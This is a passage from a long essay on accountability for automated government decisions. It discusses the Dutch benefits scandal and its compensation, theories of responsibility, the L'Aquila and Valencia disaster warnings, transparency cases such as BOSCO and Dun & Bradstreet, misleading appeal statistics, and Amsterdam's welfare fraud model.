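Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, resigned in December 2019. At a parliamentary committee's hearings a year later, former directors of the tax authority blamed the social affairs ministry, and the ministry's officials blamed the tax authority the next day. The committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised both, along with the cabinet, the Council of State and parliament. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte won the election and remained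 prime minister until 2024.

The finance ministry asked prosecutors to investigate its own tax authority for discrimination, but in January 2021 they declined. They saw no evidence of a crime and said the state's immunity also covered officials who carried out its policy. In their view, those responsible should answer to politicians and voters. The data protection authority called the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory and later fined it, which moved public money within the state.

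### Compensation for the Dutch parents

After the committee's report, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. About 69,000 people applied and it recognised just over 43,000, according to the government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). By February 2026 it had assessed them all, though about 7,400 were contesting the result.

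The average payment was just over €40,000, which did not cover every loss. By March about 19,000 parents had asked for more, for example because they had lost a home or a job, and 3,300 had received it. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), about 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government therefore asked them to switch to quicker schemes based on standard amounts. Junior minister Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose advice the authority had ignored in 2017, told parliament that one of these schemes was settling about 300 claims a month in September. She said it needs to settle at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports.

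The government may also have paid people it never harmed. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents did not qualify, at a cost of at least €600 million. The ministry will not ask for the money back. Senior officials and politicians also ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

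Some families also lost their children to foster care. The government promised to review the files on all these removals but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of an affected mother. She had received €197,092, and the children between €6,000 and €8,000 each. The judges reasoned that the benefit rules protect the parent who claims, so wronging the mother did not automatically make the state liable to her children. They found it liable because it had a separate duty under the UN's children's rights convention to consider the children's interests. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* adds that the court treated the family as exceptional, so other children cannot count on the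 same result.

The five senses of responsibility fall on different people here:

| Sense | Who, in the Dutch affair |
|---|---|
| Caused the harm | The officials who picked out parents and sent the demands, and the judges who upheld them |
| Had a duty to prevent it | The authority's managers, the ministers in charge and the judges |
| Deserve blame | Mainly those who knew of the warnings and carried on |
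| Owe compensation | The state, and therefore taxpayers |
| Owe an explanation | The ministers, to parliament, and the authority, to the parents |

Palmen now has to arrange compensation, and answer to parliament for the delays, for a harm that she tried to stop.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. The argument has four steps:

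1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from its maker to its operator. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible for what it does. If it does not, the maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
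4. Neither of them has enough control to be responsible, and nor does anyone else.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The maker might be able to prove that waiting times would fall overall, but could not have foreseen that particular wait. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and so has to face the gap in responsibility.

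Many government systems do not fit the third step, because their developers train them once and the agency uses them unchanged until the next version. But nobody can reliably predict what a large neural network will do in a given case, so the worry remains even when a system does not learn during use.

The best objection is that people can control the use of a system without controlling each output. A benefits agency may be unable to tell which claims its model will get wrong, but it can find out that the model gets 5% of them wrong. It also decides whether to use the model, for which claims and with what checks. If it never measured the errors, or knew about them and did nothing to protect claimants, it deserves blame for that. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer system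 to sell. But a public agency can usually go on deciding cases as it did before.

The objection does not cover every case. Matthias also describes a system that looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, accepting that it would sometimes alarm healthy people as a result. If they tested it well and explained its limits, perhaps nobody deserves blame when it frightens a healthy patient. The patient could still receive compensation and an explanation. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, so the gap mainly concerns blame.

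### The problem of many hands

Even without machine learning, there may be no one who deserves the blame when a system fails. The political theorist Dennis Thompson explained why in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. But many officials take part in a government decision, and most of them contribute a little and see only part of it. It can therefore be hard, even in principle, to find anyone who meets those conditions for the outcome as a whole.

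Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they did and what they knew, rather than blame whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Blaming the person in charge may punish someone who could not have known, and can become a ritual in which a minister accepts responsibility and nothing else happens. Blaming the whole organisation excuses the individuals who could have acted.

The best objection to using "many hands" as an excuse is that blame does not shrink as more people become involved. If two officials both know that a demand is wrong and either could stop it, each is fully to blame for letting it go out. It is often hard to prove who knew, but good records can help. In the Dutch affair, for example, Palmen put her advice in a memo, so investigators could ask who had read it.

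Records are less helpful for assigning responsibility when everyone acted reasonably. Legislators might leave out a hardship clause because they expect officials to be sensible. Officials might apply the law strictly because they expect the courts to correct any injustice, and judges might uphold the officials' decisions because they think the legislators wanted the law applied that way. Each would be relying on a safeguard that someone else thought was unnecessary. If nobody had the job of checking how these decisions worked together, the only people to blame may be those who set up the process that way.

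### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the people who operate an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Automation reduces what operators know and control but leaves them closest to the accident. Investigators and reporters look first at whoever was closest, so they pay less attention to the designers and managers.

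Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. News reports blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators helped cause the accident, but not that they deserved most of the blame.

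The British subpostmasters fit this description even better, since they operated Horizon, could not see inside it and went to prison for its errors.

One objection to the term "crumple zone" is that it assumes the operator is wrongly blamed without showing it. Some operators have all the information and power they need and are careless, and anyone accused of a mistake can claim to be a scapegoat. Blame also does not always fall on the nearest person. In the Dutch affair, it fell most publicly on ministers, while few people could name the officials who sent the demands. The idea is therefore more useful as a reason to re-examine who had control than as a verdict. One way to do this is to ask whether the operator had the authority, information, time, skill and protection that real oversight requires.

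### Assigning responsibility in advance

Before an institution uses a system, it can make a named person responsible for approving it, tracking its errors and stopping it if necessary. That person accepts the risk of outputs that nobody can predict, which answers much of Matthias's worry. Giving that person a duty to watch the whole process also makes it harder for officials to rely on safeguards that do not exist. Legislation can go further and make the agency pay for certain harms even if nobody was at fault.

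Naming an official as responsible for a system can give them a duty, but an official who did everything the job required does not deserve blame just because the system failed. If the official has no budget for testing and no power to stop the system, the agency has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. The official also needs good records, because complex technology makes it harder to reconstruct what went wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*).

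### L'Aquila: convictions over a reassurance

The same questions arise when officials warn the public too late or tell people they are safe. Two well-known cases, in Italy and Spain, did not involve AI.

In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes alarmed the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 31 March the national civil protection department brought a panel of experts there. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. He also agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

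In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and giving false reassurance, which persuaded some residents to stay indoors after a tremor instead of going outside, as local families had long done. Many foreign news reports wrongly said that Italy had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

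The scientists could not have known that a large earthquake was coming. Small shocks make one somewhat more likely, though usually still improbable, so calling it "unlikely" would have been accurate, but saying there was "no danger" was not. A family in an old stone house might have slept outside if it had heard "unlikely" instead of "no danger".

### Valencia: an alert that came too late

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 234 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. A red alert from the state weather agency, Aemet, had been in force since 7:36 that morning, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026). At midday the region's president, Carlos Mazón, told reporters that the storm was moving towards the hills of Cuenca and should weaken around 6 pm.

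The regional authorities did not send an alert to mobile phones until 20:11. By then, the streets were under a metre and a half of water in the town of Benetússer, where 11 people died, mostly in garages. Its mayor told the investigating judge that an earlier message telling people to stay out of garages and go upstairs would have saved many lives, according to Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana*. laSexta's *La jueza de Catarroja recuerda el "auténtico infierno" que vivieron las víctimas* reports that most of the province's victims died before the alert went out.

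According to *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026), a senior emergency official testified that the emergency message was delayed by a debate about whether to tell people to stay indoors and by changes to the wording. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, had said that the message was entirely up to the technical staff, but a video that emerged in 2025 shows her dictating parts of it.

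Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra is investigating Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, over possible negligent homicide. Mazón resigned in November 2025. In February 2026 the judge asked the regional high court to investigate him too, because only that court could investigate a sitting member of the regional parliament. She argued that his absence, much of it spent in a restaurant's private room, had a decisive effect on the deaths, according to infoLibre's *La jueza de la dana pide al TSJCV imputar a Mazón*.

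In March, the five judges of Valencia's high court unanimously refused to investigate Mazón. Negligent homicide by omission requires a specific legal duty to prevent the harm, and they found that he had none, according to RTVE's *El Tribunal Superior valenciano rechaza investigar a Mazón* (2026). They said they could consider only criminal responsibility, not moral or political responsibility. A region's leader can therefore lack the duty that criminal law requires, even if their absence may have helped to cause a disaster.

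As of 2 December 2026, Pradas and Argüeso were still the only people under investigation, and the case had not reached trial. In October the judge said there were clear signs that the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, were avoidable, according to *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (Europa Press, 2026). By then the file had grown to 71 volumes and 690 statements. Several lawyers doubt that the investigation will finish before April 2027, according to *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos* (Pellicer Terol, 2026).

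Another court is investigating who doctored and leaked a recording of a phone call from that day, in which an Aemet employee mentioned the storm moving towards Cuenca. In November 2026 a former official testified that Pradas had ordered him to obtain the recording, according to RTVE's *Un ex alto cargo declara que Pradas le ordenó conseguir el audio* (2026). Pradas denies it and points to the president's office. She says everyone is using her as a scapegoat, according to Europa Press' *Pradas niega haber pedido la grabación del audio de la dana manipulado*. The doctored recording could have shifted blame from the people who decided when to send the alert to a weather agency employee who had no say in it.

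### How fear of blame affects warnings

An official who mainly wants to avoid blame will treat a warning the same way as a system's advice. If M is the blame for a missed disaster and A is the blame for a false alarm, the official will issue a warning when the probability of the disaster exceeds A / (A + M).

Suppose the cost-loss rule says to warn the public when the chance of a flood is above 10%. If a missed flood can lead to prison and a false alarm only to complaints, a missed flood might be 19 times as bad for the official as a false alarm. The official will then issue a warning whenever the chance is above 5%, which is too often. If businesses and politicians make a false alarm as bad for the official as a missed flood, the official will wait until the chance exceeds 50% and give no warning on many days when people should stay at home.

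Fear of blame can also make experts unwilling to speak. After the L'Aquila convictions, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the national panel of experts, saying it could no longer work calmly. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in Tuscany, officials in the Garfagnana area urged residents to spend a night outside their homes, and no large earthquake followed. The officials may have been sensibly cautious or afraid of another trial, but one episode isn't enough to tell which.

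Removing the fear altogether would be a mistake, because an official who ignores a clear duty to warn people should expect consequences. Courts and inquiries can reduce the harm this fear does by judging officials on what they knew at the time and how they used it. An agency can also publish its warning thresholds in advance. An official who followed them can then defend a false alarm, and one who ignored them has to explain why.

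### When a private supplier builds the system

British public bodies have signed more than 1,500 AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. When an outside company supplies a system that fails, the company may have caused the fault, but the agency chose to use the system and still owes a duty to the person affected.

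A contract can divide the cost of a failure between the agency and its supplier. For example, a supplier might limit its liability to the £2 million it receives in fees. If its software causes £50 million in wrongful debts, the agency will have to cover the other £48 million. The people with the debts usually have no contract with the supplier, so they have to pursue the agency. The agency should not be able to turn them away by citing a clause they never agreed to. English judges took a similar view of the police's equality duty in the Bridges case on facial recognition.

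A disclaimer is an attempt to shift responsibility to the user. New York City's MyCity chatbot carried a notice that business owners should not treat its answers as legal advice. Such a notice is fair if people have easy access to a better source. Otherwise it mainly protects the agency, since people who could check the answers would have little need for the chatbot.

Secrecy makes it harder for an agency to explain a failure. A supplier may refuse to reveal how a model works, as the facial recognition company did, or may hold the only records of a system's faults, as Fujitsu did with Horizon. A company that provides a language model may also update it, so the version that gave a wrong answer in March no longer exists by June. An agency has the most power to prevent these problems before it signs a contract, when it can require access for testing, notice of changes, copies of old versions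 or at least their logs, and prompt reports of faults found by other customers. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also wants public bodies to report incidents involving AI and to avoid being locked in to one supplier. An agency that cannot afford to leave its supplier has little chance of making it answer questions.

Hurricane forecasting has a clearer division of responsibility. Google DeepMind supplies one of the best models, but the National Hurricane Center issues the official forecast. Google tells visitors to its public forecast site to rely on their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings, and that disclaimer is reasonable because the Center has accepted responsibility for them. When the Center scores its forecasts, it does not excuse errors that came from relying on a supplier's model.

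The Center cannot explain why Google's neural network put a storm in one place rather than another, but it can justify relying on the model by showing how large its past errors were and what other forecasts were available that day. That is usually enough for a forecast. A parent who has to repay €12,000 needs more than evidence that the system is generally accurate, because the authority is making a claim about what that parent did. If the supplier's secrecy prevents the authority from giving its reasons for that claim, the authority should not use the system to make the claim.

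## Notice, reasons and appeal

A parent who has to repay €12,000 needs the authority's reasons in order to dispute them. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a result and have it corrected. A legal right of appeal is only part of it. The person has to:

1. learn that an agency has made a decision about them, and that a system produced it or helped to;
2. get the reasons;
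3. challenge the facts or the rule behind the decision;
4. reach a reviewer who can change the result;
5. get the correction into the data that caused the error.

Suppose a mother's Child Benefit stops because airline records show her leaving the UK on a flight she had cancelled. If the agency's letter goes to an old address, she cannot answer it. If it doesn't mention the flight, she may send her children's school reports instead of the airline's cancellation email, which would settle the matter. If the airline won't confirm the cancellation, she knows what is wrong but can't prove it. The clerk who reads her evidence may believe her but have no power to restart the payment. And if the payment restarts while the travel database still lists her as abroad, the next data match may stop it again.

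If any step fails, the others are of little use. British subpostmasters knew how much money the Post Office said was missing, but they could not get the records they needed to show that the figure was wrong. An agency that rewrites its letters in plain English will help few people if its reviewers must accept whatever the software produces.

### What an explanation has to contain

An agency can explain how its system works, explain one result, or give someone what they need to contest that result. If software refuses a family a heating subsidy, the agency might explain that the system compares household income with a limit that rises with the number of children. To explain the result, it would add that the system found one child and an income of €21,000, €1,000 over the limit. To contest the refusal, the family also needs to know where those figures came from and what the law requires. They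 may then notice that the income includes wages from a job that has ended, or that the system missed a new baby.

A clear and accurate explanation of a decision can still omit the grounds for challenging it. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have told people how much lower their averaged pay would have to be for them to owe nothing, without revealing that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt. But someone with payslips showing no earnings could dispute the debt without knowing how the calculation worked.

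### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the agency supplied nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, took the agency's side.

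In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the process meets this duty, because neither is short and clear enough. It may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. If a woman is refused a contract and learns that she would have got it with fewer missed payments, she can check whether she really missed them. If she learns that a different postcode would have changed the result, she can ask why her address should matter.

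An expert advising the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose more, including the formula, the woman's value on each factor and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. The EU judges cared more about whether she could understand it. Both concerns are sound, because a clear summary may be false and most people cannot use a formula. An agency could give the person a summary and let an independent expert check it against the formula.

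Under the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled out that blanket exclusion.

Public bodies have the same duty as companies, but only for decisions that count as automated under the regulation. (The court's earlier SCHUFA ruling extended that category to some credit scores.) If an official has a meaningful say in the outcome, the affected person has to rely on other laws to get reasons.

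### Secret formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this means welfare recipients must be given the reasons and a chance to answer them before their payments stop. Two disputes over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, tested how this requirement applies when a formula determines the decision.

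Idaho used a formula in a spreadsheet to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut many of the budgets, families asked how it had calculated the new figures, and it refused to tell them because it considered the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the judge made the state disclose the formula. The disclosure revealed that the designers had discarded about two-thirds of their records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the court ruled that the formula set budgets arbitrarily and so violated due process. Access to the formula let the families show that the method was unsound for everyone, when otherwise each family could only have argued that its own budget was too small.

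In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care each person needed and began using an algorithm that sorted people into categories by fixed rules. The algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge found that year that the state's notices did not explain such cuts well enough to satisfy due process. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the algorithm because the state had not properly told the public it was replacing the nurses' judgement.

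The litigation also exposed mistakes in the Arkansas software, which left out diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy. No patient could have found these mistakes by reading their letter, even though the system was far simpler than a neural network.

### Spain's BOSCO software

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Suppliers enter an applicant's details into BOSCO, a government program that checks them against official records and shows a green or red flag. BOSCO is meant to apply the rules as written in a regulation, without machine learning. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a judgment of Spain's supreme court, the supplier must follow the flag, and a red one comes without reasons unless the program could not complete the check. An applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer services, but without knowing what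 to dispute.

In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, asked the government for the program's specification, test results and source code. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. In 2019 Civio revealed errors that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its paper *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio told the court that the program had refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require.

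At the time, only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount. Civio blamed the complicated application process, the faulty software and the failure to give reasons in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The gap does not measure BOSCO's errors, because many of the people without the discount may never have applied.

Two lower courts upheld the ministry's refusal to release the code. Besides copyright, the case for secrecy ran roughly as follows:

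1. Any program may have security flaws that nobody has found yet.
2. Attackers who can read the code will find them more easily, and the ministry may not notice an attack through a flaw it doesn't know about.
3. BOSCO connects to sensitive records, such as people's income, their disabilities and whether they are victims of gender-based violence, so a break-in could do serious harm.
4. Applicants do not need the code, because the specification shows how the program works and they can challenge a wrong refusal.
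5. The state should therefore keep the code secret.

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to give Civio BOSCO's code. It accepted that disclosure carries some risk, but this is true of every program, and if the risk were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public system. Outside scrutiny can also find flaws early enough to fix them. The judges thought the specification inadequate because only the code would show whether the program followed the regulation. They gave copyright little weight, since the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty rather than to sell it, and a confidentiality agreement could limit misuse.

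The judges' example of safe disclosure is less convincing. They cited Spain's publication of the code for Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. But that app was designed not to collect people's identities, whereas BOSCO draws on tax and welfare records. A program connected to such records is a good candidate for controlled access, in which independent experts examine the code under a duty of confidence and publish only their findings.

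Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, argues that nobody needs the source code to check BOSCO for errors, and that reasons in plain language matter more. Civio found errors without the code, which supports the first point, but there may be others that are visible only in the code. Plain reasons do matter more to the applicant, because a widow whom the program has wrongly refused needs one sentence telling her why. An organisation checking whether the program treats all widows lawfully may still need the code.

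The ruling did not require the government to publish the code of every public system. At the end of 2025, more than seven years after requesting the code in this case, Civio was still waiting for it, according to its *Management Report 2025*.

### Why appeal figures mislead

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Of the people it treats wrongly, 10% appeal, as do 1% of those it treats correctly. If reviewers always reach the right answer, 100 appeals will succeed and 90 will fail, a success rate of about 53%.

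If an agency gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong and reviewers overturn 100 of them, its error rate is 10% and 900 wrong decisions stand. A critic might still conclude that the agency gets half its decisions wrong, and the agency might reply that reviewers overturned only 1%. Both would be using accurate figures.

The same figures could come from a much better agency or a much worse one:

| | Good agency | Agency above | Bad agency |
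|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions (of 10,000) | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly treated people who appeal | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Other people who appeal | 0.9% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Successful appeals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | about 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Success rate | 53% | 53% | 53% |

If e is the error rate, a the share of wrongly treated people who appeal and b the share of others who do, then

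success rate = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

An agency knows the success rate but not a or b, so it cannot work out e. Changes in that rate are just as hard to interpret. If the agency in the example started giving clear reasons, and 30% of the people it had wronged appealed instead of 10%, the success rate would rise to 77% even though its decisions were no worse. If the agency made it harder to appeal, fewer people would, and its decisions might look more accurate.

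Successful appeals are still useful, because they set a minimum for the number of errors and can reveal their causes. To estimate the error rate, the agency has to re-examine a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of it.

### Who appeals and who gives up

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a version of the US public health insurance programme for older people. In 2022 they wholly or partly refused 3.4 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only about 10% of these refusals, but when they did, the insurers reversed 83% in whole or in part. The people who appealed may have had the strongest cases, but many of the others would probably have won too.

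Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday's *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003) examines why people did not appeal when two English councils refused them help with homelessness. Some did not know that they could ask for a review. Others doubted that a council would overrule itself, thought the rules left no room for a different answer, or were exhausted. A few no longer needed the help. A computer's result may strengthen the impression that the rules allow only one answer, though the study did not test this.

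People who appeal often need help to win. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office found that claimants with a representative at disability benefit hearings were almost three times as likely to succeed as those without one. Representatives may choose stronger cases, so their help probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

People dropped more than a third of the completed review requests about Australia's home care tool. The figures do not show how many of these people had a good case. But illness, poverty and difficulty with official letters are common reasons for needing a benefit, and they also make it harder to appeal. An agency that relies on appeals to catch its errors is therefore likely to miss many that affect the people who most need the money. It can reduce this problem by taking appeals over the telephone, paying for independent advisers and continuing payments until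 the reviewer decides.

### When one fault affects thousands

An individual appeal works well for a mistake in one person's case, such as a wrong date of birth, but it is a poor way to fix a faulty rule because the reviewer decides only the case at hand. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The people who won had their debts set aside. The department did not challenge the rulings, but it went on averaging other people's incomes for more than two years. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so almost nobody else learned that the argument had worked.

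People with small losses can rarely afford to prove a software fault alone. If a fault costs 10,000 people €300 each and an expert investigation costs €500,000, none of them would pay for it alone, but if they all sue together they can split the cost at €50 each. A group can also show a pattern, as the 555 subpostmasters did, and a court order against the method can protect people who never complained.

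Group actions take years, and legal costs used up most of the subpostmasters' first settlement. A settlement may also come before important evidence emerges, as it did with Robodebt in 2021, or end the case without a ruling on whether the method was lawful. People whose losses differ may still need individual assessments afterwards.

Claimants also need to show a fault that affected them all, and a neural network's scattered mistakes may not amount to one. They may still be able to argue that the agency never tested the system or never gave anyone adequate reasons, since either failure would have wronged them all in the same way.

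A tribunal can get some of the benefits of a group action by choosing one typical appeal as a test case, pausing similar appeals and publishing its ruling. Spanish law lets anyone request public information, so an organisation can also act without having suffered a loss, as Civio did.

### Why nobody appeals against a forecast

An appeal requires a decision about a particular person that a reviewer can correct. A hurricane forecast is not about any one person, and no reviewer can establish where the storm will go before it arrives. Revising the predicted track after one resident's appeal would change the forecast for everyone else without affecting the storm. A tornado warning usually expires before anyone could arrange a hearing.

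The public needs other ways to challenge forecasts and warnings. Anyone can check past forecasts against observations if both are public. Residents can object to a warning threshold or an evacuation map before the season starts, when there is time to change it. Afterwards they can report that an alert never reached them or that its translation was wrong, and an inquiry can examine why officials waited. If somebody broke a legal duty, a court may award compensation, but by then it is too late to correct the warning.

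A forecast can also lead to a decision about one person, who should then be able to appeal it. Suppose a ministry refuses a farmer drought compensation because its model predicted enough rain for the district. The farmer can produce a rain gauge reading from the farm, and can also argue that the law provides compensation for droughts that happen, whatever the ministry had forecast. A reviewer does not have to decide whether the model is generally good at predicting rain.

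## Audit and public disclosure

In an audit, someone other than the people who run a system examines it or its use against stated criteria. Audits can find errors that nobody has complained about, whereas appeals and lawsuits depend on someone who has lost something and decides to fight. The US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts, which is not strictly an audit, but anyone can repeat the calculations using the published data.

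### What auditors can look for

An auditor can examine whether a system is lawful, whether its outputs are correct, how it affects people or how officials use it day to day, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

| Subject of the audit | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | The statute, the rules in the software and any internal legal advice | A lawful system that is often wrong |
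| Technical performance | Outputs and true outcomes for a fair sample of cases | An unlawful rule that the software applies perfectly |
| Effects on people | Results for different groups, and contact with people afterwards | People who never applied, and the reason for a difference between groups |
| Daily use | Records of overrides, observation and confidential interviews | A fault in a method that every official follows correctly |

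Australia's Robodebt software would have passed a performance test that checked only whether it divided annual pay by 26 correctly. An audit of its legality could have ended the scheme. The Ombudsman attempted one in 2017, but the department gave a false account of its earlier legal advice. An auditor who cannot demand the original documents has to trust the agency to describe them honestly.

Daily use is the hardest thing to audit from a desk. If council staff secretly use ChatGPT, for example, this will not appear in the records of the council's approved systems. A fraud model might be equally accurate for everyone while the investigations it triggers harm some people more than others, since a month's delay matters most to a family with no savings. An agency that announces its system has passed an audit should therefore also say what the auditor examined.

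### When outcomes exist only for the people selected

Suppose a city receives 1,000 benefit applications. Its model selects 100 for investigation, and investigators find serious mistakes in 40 of them. Nobody investigates the other 900. The city's records would look the same in both of these situations:

| | Few mistakes missed | Many mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among the 100 selected | 40 | 40 |
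| Mistakes among the other 900 | 18 | 360 |
| Share of all mistakes that the model found | 69% | 10% |
| Applications classified correctly | 92% | 58% |

If there are 360 mistakes among the other applications, the model is useless, because investigators would have found just as many mistakes by checking 100 applications at random. The city cannot tell from its records whether this is the case.

It can find out by investigating a random sample of the 900. A sample of 100 would contain about two mistakes in the first situation and about 40 in the second. The estimate would be rough, since two mistakes in 100 are compatible with anything from 2 to about 63 among all 900, but the sample would be enough to show that the model does better than chance.

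Records of past investigations can also make one group look worse than another. Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 applicants, with mistakes in 5% of applications. If investigators check 400 people in one neighbourhood and 100 in the other, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first and five in the second. A model trained to count unchecked applications as free of mistakes will rate the first neighbourhood as four times as risky. An agency that follows the model will then send more investigators there, and they will find more mistakes.

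Random checks burden people with investigations that nothing in their applications prompted. An agency can reduce this burden by having staff re-examine the papers without contacting the applicant, but the staff will miss anything that only a bank statement or an interview would reveal.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to build a fair welfare fraud model, and put even more effort into checking whether it was fair. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

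When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to send to an investigator. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find a higher share of real mistakes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

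The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

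The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Errors as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Errors as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Errors as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

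The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures. It disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the remaining one, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be mistaken. The city chose to equalise errors as a share of each whole group, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally.

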